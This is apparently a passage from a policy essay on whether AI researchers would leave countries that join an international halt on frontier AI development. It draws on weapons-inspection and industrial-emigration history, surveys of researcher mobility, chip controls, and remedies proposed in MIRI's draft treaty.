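Iraq's list of people in its weapons programmes was badly incomplete. Hans Blix, the chief UN weapons inspector, told the Security Council in January 2003 that it had about 400 names from the chemical, biological and missile programmes. Earlier UN inspectors had learned of more than 3,500 people in those programmes from interviews in the 1990s and from documents. Iraq added about 80 names after Blix complained, but the list still covered only roughly 14% of the people the UN already knew about. Some of the 3,500 had probably died, emigrated or done minor jobs, so the real shortfall may have been smaller.

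The inspectors filled the gaps mainly from their own archives and by asking Iraq to name people who had done specific jobs. In February, for example, Iraq named 83 people who it said had helped destroy chemical weapons in 1991. These people could serve as witnesses if they were telling the truth. But without the older records, the inspectors would have had little idea that the first list was so short.

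### Interviews that few people wanted

The inspectors had the right to question people in private but could not make them feel safe. The first two scientists they interviewed refused to talk without an Iraqi official present (Fox News' *Iraq Hands Over List of 500 Scientists to U.N.*). By late January, Blix's team had asked 11 people for private interviews in Baghdad, and all had refused. By 7 March, the team had asked 38 people and ten had accepted, seven of them in the previous week, when war was close.

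Blix suggested, plausibly, that scientists brought an official along so that they could later prove they had said nothing the government disliked. Even the inspectors' publicity could add to the pressure. A press statement from the IAEA (2002), the UN's nuclear agency, named a metallurgist whom inspectors had questioned the day before, and it corrected their previous account of the interview.

American officials wanted to question Iraqi scientists abroad, and the Security Council had authorised this and the removal of the scientists' families from Iraq. Blix was reluctant. He had remarked earlier that he did not run a "defection agency", and he told the council that the practical arrangements needed careful thought (RFE/RL (2002)). A scientist might have had to bring many relatives or leave some of them to face the government. The inspectors left Iraq in March 2003, just before the American-led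 invasion, without having interviewed anyone abroad.

American-led investigators later concluded that Iraq had destroyed its stockpile of chemical weapons in 1991. The scientists who denied that it existed had mostly been telling the truth. Their refusal to be interviewed alone looked suspicious at the time but is better explained by fear. Inspectors under a halt agreement could just as easily mistake a nervous engineer's fear for deception. The interviews in MIRI's draft treaty could make this more likely, because they would allow the engineer's home state to supervise, and the inspectors in Iraq had tried to avoid having an official supervise.

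### What held people in each case

British penalties were least effective against craftsmen who had already decided to leave. An official had to identify a craftsman at the port, or a consul had to find him abroad, where he had often already found a better job. The penalties could also discourage craftsmen who had left temporarily from ever returning. A prison sentence for doing AI research abroad might have the same effect on researchers.

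Western grants gave Russian scientists a reason to stay without frightening them. The grants would have been less effective if a rich country had been recruiting the same scientists. British craftsmen could go to French and American employers who offered good wages, whereas the Russians' alternatives were poor, isolated countries where many of them would not have wanted to live. The difference in results may owe as much to the destinations as to the policies. For AI, it is therefore important to know whether any non-participating state could offer researchers good pay, a pleasant place to live and enough chips.

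The Iraqi government's control over its citizens, not inspection, kept scientists in Iraq. Inspectors could make it riskier to restart a weapons programme by watching the sites and people it would need, but they relied on the same government to make those people available. Inspection might work better in a country where scientists could speak freely and sue the government, though such a country would also find it harder to stop them from leaving.

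### Faster learning, remote work and scarce chips

AI skills take less time to learn than a Georgian mill apprentice's did. Slater spent years in the mill before he emigrated, whereas Luan said that some of the best people in AI had only three or four years' experience. A government that could not recruit foreign experts might train its own within a few years, with help from published methods. Holding today's experts in place would cause a shorter delay than it did in the cotton industry, unless a halt also stopped others from learning.

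Remote work weakens border controls even more. Slater had to cross the Atlantic because nobody could have learned to build his machines from a few letters. An AI engineer can teach a foreign team by video call, read its error logs and correct its code the same afternoon. The teaching that Parrish and Robinson describe at least had a student list and took place in a building that officials could inspect and close. Officials would need an informant or much more intrusive surveillance to detect a private video call.

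An emigrant pre-training engineer's knowledge would be less useful on its own than Slater's was, because the engineer would also need chips, much as a nuclear scientist needs uranium or plutonium. Slater's backers could build his machines with local materials and craftsmen, so his knowledge was most of what they lacked. An engineer could not recreate the chip industry from memory. Scher and colleagues note that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, has about 90% of the market for making the most advanced logic chips, and that only ASML makes the machines needed to print them.

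A researcher with only small clusters would make slow progress. According to the draft treaty, the largest cluster left unmonitored would need about two years to complete a training run large enough to be banned. That delay would protect a halt well at first, but more efficient training methods would shorten it.

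## Whether researchers would move to states outside an agreement

If only some countries joined a halt agreement, researchers who wanted to keep building frontier models could move to a country that still allowed it. Some people expect this to undermine a halt. They argue that few researchers can advance frontier AI, so even a small group could greatly help a project abroad, and a non-participating state would pay them well to come. They expect other governments to foresee the loss, and some to refuse to join an agreement that would send their best researchers to a rival.

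The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which wrote the draft treaty, accepts much of this argument in a post on partial adoption. It also warns that reluctance to join could spread. Companies outside the agreement could make huge profits by continuing, so they would lobby their governments to stay out, and more cautious companies elsewhere would not want to compete with them.

Scher and colleagues think that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, they expect the next developer to catch up in a couple of years. Experienced researchers who emigrated could shorten that time.

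### How much a few people can do

Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, traced 100 researchers with first degrees from China who were at American institutions in 2019. All had papers accepted that year at NeurIPS, one of the top AI conferences. By 2025 ten had left for Chinese companies or universities. Two of the ten, including Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI, had founded start-ups, two had leading roles at large technology companies, and five were professors at top universities.

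Yang needed a lot of money and staff. Moonshot has raised more than a billion dollars, and it credited 168 people on Kimi K2. China already had plenty of suitable engineers. The Hoover Institution (2026) found that over half of the 356 people credited on DeepSeek's main papers had never had an affiliation outside China. A small country without that workforce would have to recruit both the leader and most of the team from abroad.

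### What researchers said they would do

*Skilled and Mobile* (Zwetsloot, Kahn and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey from autumn 2019 that 524 of 3,030 invited authors from two leading AI conferences completed. The survey asked which countries respondents had more than a 25% chance of moving to within three years. Among those living outside the United States, 58% chose it. Britain came next with 35%, followed by Canada with 28%, Switzerland with 25% and France with 16%. A coalition led by the United States would probably ask all of these countries to join early, so the top destinations were mostly places that a halt might cover.

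In a decision to move, 91% of respondents said professional opportunities mattered, 79% lifestyle and culture, 66% the political climate and 60% personal relations. A halt would make professional opportunities a reason to leave the participating states, since they would no longer offer frontier work. The other reasons would still favour the countries where most researchers have chosen to live.

Visa trouble also affects whether researchers move. CSET's *Immigration Pathways and Plans of AI Talent*, a survey by a research centre at Georgetown University, found that 60% of non-citizens with AI doctorates who worked in the United States had significant difficulties with its immigration system. Of those, 77% said the difficulties made them more likely to leave. But among people who had already left, more cited jobs (58%) or family and friends (57%) than the immigration system (33%).

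Both surveys predate ChatGPT, and people seem to overstate how likely they are to move. Among the American residents whom Zwetsloot and colleagues surveyed, 63% named at least one country they had more than a 25% chance of moving to within three years. If these estimates had been accurate, at least 16% would have left in that time. Yet only 13 of the 100 researchers in Sheehan and Zhuang's study left American institutions in six years, although many had family in China and faced growing suspicion in the United States. The pandemic may explain part of the difference.

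A 2012 survey of *Nature* readers found a similar gap between admiring a country's science and wanting to live there. More than 60% expected the best physical and biological science to be happening in China by 2020, but only 8% said they would move there.

### Where they have gone

Thirteen departures in six years is about 2.3% of the group per year. Ten of the 13 went to China, which would be a founding member of the halt that MIRI proposes. The other three went elsewhere, a rate of about 0.5% per year. At that rate, about 25 of 5,000 frontier researchers would leave each year for countries other than China, and some of them would choose another participating state.

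Three cases in a sample of 100 are too few to rely on, and the true share over six years could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 8%. Sheehan and Zhuang also classified institutions by where they are headquartered, so an engineer who moved to an American company's office abroad would count as having stayed.

Returns to China may have risen since. InfoCom's *Η επιστροφή κορυφαίων επιστημόνων AI στην Κίνα ανατρέπει τις ισορροπίες* (2026) cites recruiters who counted more than 30 senior researchers moving from the United States to China in twelve months, up from single digits the year before. Recruiters have an interest in making this trend look large. The Business Times' *归国者：中国人工智能人才回流内幕* cites a broader analysis by *The Economist*, which found that 28% of Chinese NeurIPS authors with foreign graduate degrees had returned by 2025, compared with 12% in 2019. That analysis compared different people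 in each year, so the increase may reflect recent graduates going home while established researchers stay.

The largest recent study is the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, which covers more than 10,000 authors from NeurIPS 2025 and treats the country of a person's first degree as their country of origin. Its migration figures count everyone in the study who works outside their country of origin, whenever they left, so they don't measure how many people moved in a single year.

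When researchers have a choice, far more still move from China to the United States than the other way. For every researcher with an American first degree who works in China, about 30 with Chinese first degrees work in the United States. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) notes that China has offered foreign scientists a new visa and lucrative grants over the past two years. These incentives do not seem to have been enough to solve its recruitment problem.

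Segye Ilbo's *최상위 AI 인재들, 美보다 中 많이 선택…韓 4위 부상* (2026), a Korean newspaper report, gives counts from the same sample that roughly indicate how many researchers would be outside a halt before anyone moved.

| Countries in the agreement | Share of sampled researchers working elsewhere |
|---|---|
| United States | 66% |
| United States and China | 25% |
| The same, plus Europe and Britain | 15% |
| The same, plus South Korea | 11% |
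| The same, plus Singapore | 8% |

If only the United States and China joined, a quarter of these researchers would already live in non-participating states, which could hire them without persuading anyone to emigrate. Most of them have never worked on a frontier model, but they could learn from a few people who had.

### Who is recruiting

The United Arab Emirates ranks second in the world for net migration of AI talent, according to *UAE is magnet for AI professionals as countries compete for skilled workers* (Jassem, 2026). The ranking adjusts for the number of LinkedIn members in each country, so a small country can rank high with few arrivals. Most of the AI professionals moving to the UAE probably don't work on frontier models.

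Some researchers in Abu Dhabi train large models, including the K2-Horizon models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI). Digital Watch's *UAE university bets on AI to secure global talent* reports that the university has hired more than 100 faculty, gives every student a full scholarship and frees its professors from chasing grants. In May 2025, MBZUAI (2025) announced a new laboratory in Sunnyvale, California, to work alongside those in Paris and Abu Dhabi. The university may have chosen Silicon Valley partly because many of the people it wanted would not move to the Gulf. If the United States and France joined a halt, they could stop frontier work at the Sunnyvale and Paris laboratories.

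Saudi Arabia may have recruited more directly. Mint's *As AI race heats up, so does battle for talent* (2026) describes a Saudi engineer at OpenAI whom the FBI arrested in October 2026 on suspicion of hiding a recorder in a meeting room. Prosecutors allege that a member of the Saudi royal family had repeatedly urged him to come home and join an AI project. They also allege that he agreed his country needed him more, but said he would not leave until his shares vested. If this is true, unvested shares delayed his departure, though they would probably not do so during a halt.

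Singapore attracts whole companies as well as individuals. Chinese regulators believed Manus took 40 core technical staff with it when it moved to Singapore, according to The Business Times. Two Singaporean universities are among the 20 institutions with the most authors in the Carnegie Endowment study.

Layoffs attract recruiters too. When Meta announced in April 2026 that it would cut 10% of its staff, Allen Sun, a Beijing headhunter, quickly booked a trip to California. Mint's *China’s best and brightest tech talent is going back to China* reports that some of his clients let him match or exceed Silicon Valley salaries. A halt would put many more frontier researchers out of work at once, and recruiters from any country outside the agreement would probably come just as quickly.

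No one knows whether the Gulf states or Singapore would stay outside a halt. A small, rich state with few frontier researchers of its own would have little to lose from researchers emigrating and might gain a lot from others moving there. The MIRI team would try to persuade such states to join by giving members access to the coalition's computing clusters and blocking imports of AI services from countries that refused.

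### What an emigrant could do without chips

The MIRI team's main reply is that emigrants would have too few chips to do much damage. The coalition would stop exporting AI chips and the machines that make them. It would also monitor its own data centres, so an emigrant could not secretly rent computing power from a member state. Other countries would struggle to build their own supply because a few companies dominate each stage of production. For example, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Chips already outside the coalition would gradually break down or become obsolete.

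Researchers seem to move to where chips are available. The Business Times reported that MiroMind, an AI company with operations in China and abroad, arranged work visas in Japan and Singapore for some of its Chinese researchers so that it could use computing power overseas. Kelvin Sun, who co-founded a company that tracks AI talent, told CNA's *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* that top researchers care most about pay, compute and research freedom. He said that pay helps recruit them, but they stay for compute and impact.

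But this reply fails if a state outside the agreement already has many chips. Khaleej Times' *UAE, Saudi Arabia emerge as AI infrastructure powerhouses* (2026) describes plans for Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt computing cluster. If an H100 chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, one gigawatt could power roughly 700,000 of them. At 40% of their top speed, they could reach the limit MIRI's draft treaty sets for one training run, 10²⁴ operations, in about an hour.

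The MIRI team considers it vital that countries with many advanced chips join. The Gulf states would find it hard to refuse, since they depend on American chip suppliers. The Week's *How the Gulf has emerged the newest battleground in global AI race* (2026) reports that the United States has used chip sales to steer some Gulf AI companies towards American partners, although Chinese infrastructure still operates there. The states most able to attract researchers may therefore be among the easiest to pressure. A state that could ignore sanctions would probably have fewer chips, and an engineer's family might not want to live there.

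Chip controls do much less to stop people from inventing new methods, because an emigrant could find enough chips to develop many of them in almost any country. She would not have to train a frontier model herself. If she published a method that cut the compute needed for training by a factor of ten, people with hidden chips could use it anywhere, including in participating states. The MIRI team acknowledges that algorithmic progress outside the coalition could eventually cancel the coalition's advantage in chips, but thinks a state with little compute would need many years to do this. That may be right, but nobody has measured how quickly a small group of experts would make progress without large experiments.

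### Four remedies

The MIRI team also proposes measures aimed at the researchers themselves. The first is a duty not to assist banned research, which would still apply when they are abroad. An American who helped train a frontier model in a non-participating state would be breaking US law, even if the work was legal there.

Governments can usually apply their criminal law to citizens abroad, but have less power over foreigners who have left. In the Carnegie sample, about 65% of the researchers working in the United States had first degrees from other countries, including about 36% from China. Many have probably become American citizens, but others could go home and escape American law. If China joined the agreement, it could apply the duty to its own citizens, and each additional member would extend the duty to more people. The duty could also cause trouble for a professor who answered a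 former student's technical questions by email.

The second remedy is the threat of arrest. The MIRI team wants researchers to know that they could be arrested even if they moved. A state that had recruited them would have no reason to hand them over, so they would mainly risk arrest when visiting or changing planes in a participating country. That would deter many people with parents or children there, but it could also keep emigrants from ever returning. An amnesty for those who returned and revealed what they knew would reduce that problem, though it would also make leaving less risky.

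Third, participating states would discourage researchers with sensitive knowledge from travelling to non-participating states. The MIRI team notes that the US government already does this for employees of important scientific research offices. Travel advice costs little and needs little new law, and it might prevent a conference visit from leading to a job offer. It would not stop someone who had already decided to emigrate, and it could make honest researchers hide ordinary trips.

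Finally, the coalition would fund placements in safer research for former AI developers, which would also make them more expensive to recruit. Damien Ma, who heads Carnegie China, told Lianhe Zaobao that incentives work far better than coercion for keeping talent. Placements would suit people who mainly want interesting, well-paid work near home, but they would be less effective for the few researchers whom other states wanted most. In 2025, Meta was offering some researchers packages worth $100 million. A state could make that offer to ten people for $1 billion, which might be less than the cost of a year of well-paid placements for every frontier researcher. Placements might also keep dangerous skills fresh if the safer work involved training large models.

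All four remedies could come too late. The MIRI team recommends introducing the agreement in phases, starting with transparency and confidence-building, and researchers could leave during those early phases. The US Constitution forbids Congress to punish people for acts that were legal when they committed them, but a new law could require American citizens abroad to stop frontier work from the day it took effect. Governments could reduce early departures by announcing that researchers who left early would not be exempt. They could also offer placements before introducing any restrictions, which would show how many researchers would accept one.

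### Why most researchers might stay

The opposite view is that most researchers would comply because their work, families and reputations tie them to participating states. The best evidence from AI researchers is Sheehan and Zhuang's finding that 87 of 100 stayed at American institutions. Few Soviet weapons scientists seem to have sold secrets, although many were much poorer than any AI researcher would be. Departures rose after Michigan changed its law and after the China Initiative, but from low rates.

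Some researchers might welcome a halt. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of authors at top AI conferences in which 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. But someone can believe this without supporting a ban, and many people who believe it still work on AI.

Reputation is harder to measure. A researcher who emigrated to do work that most rich countries had criminalised could lose her colleagues, her conference invitations and her chance of a job at home. These losses would matter less to someone who expected to become rich or famous by building superintelligence. Spending longer in a country may not make people much more likely to stay there. The Hoover Institution found that among DeepSeek authors who had trained in the United States, length of stay did not meaningfully predict whether they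 returned to China.

Most researchers would probably stay, but a few departures could still cause serious trouble. Suppose 150 people could lead a frontier training run, and each had a 2% chance of leaving for a non-participating state. If they decided independently, the chance of ten or more leaving would be about one in a thousand. If each had a 5% chance, it would be about one in five. But researchers influence one another, and a respected leader might take a whole team, much as Manus reportedly moved 40 people. A low departure rate could therefore be falsely reassuring, because a group might later leave together.

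### What evidence would decide

A new survey could ask frontier researchers whether they would accept a specific job offer in a named country, with a stated salary, number of chips and risk of prison at home. It should also ask whether their partners would go. Because people overstate their willingness to move, the surveyors would need to check later who had moved.

Real job losses would be more informative. Researchers could use the contributor lists on Meta's technical reports to trace where people went after the 2026 layoffs. If nearly all of them found work without leaving the country, even outside frontier AI, that would support the view that most people would comply with a halt. If whole teams accepted offers abroad, talent flight would look more serious. MBZUAI could also test this by offering the same job in Sunnyvale and Abu Dhabi and recording which location people chose.

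It would also help to know what experienced researchers can achieve with few chips. Someone could give a group of former frontier engineers a small cluster for a year, then test their best ideas in a large, supervised training run. If most failed at scale, chip controls would make emigrants much less dangerous, but if several worked, even a dozen departures could put a halt at risk.
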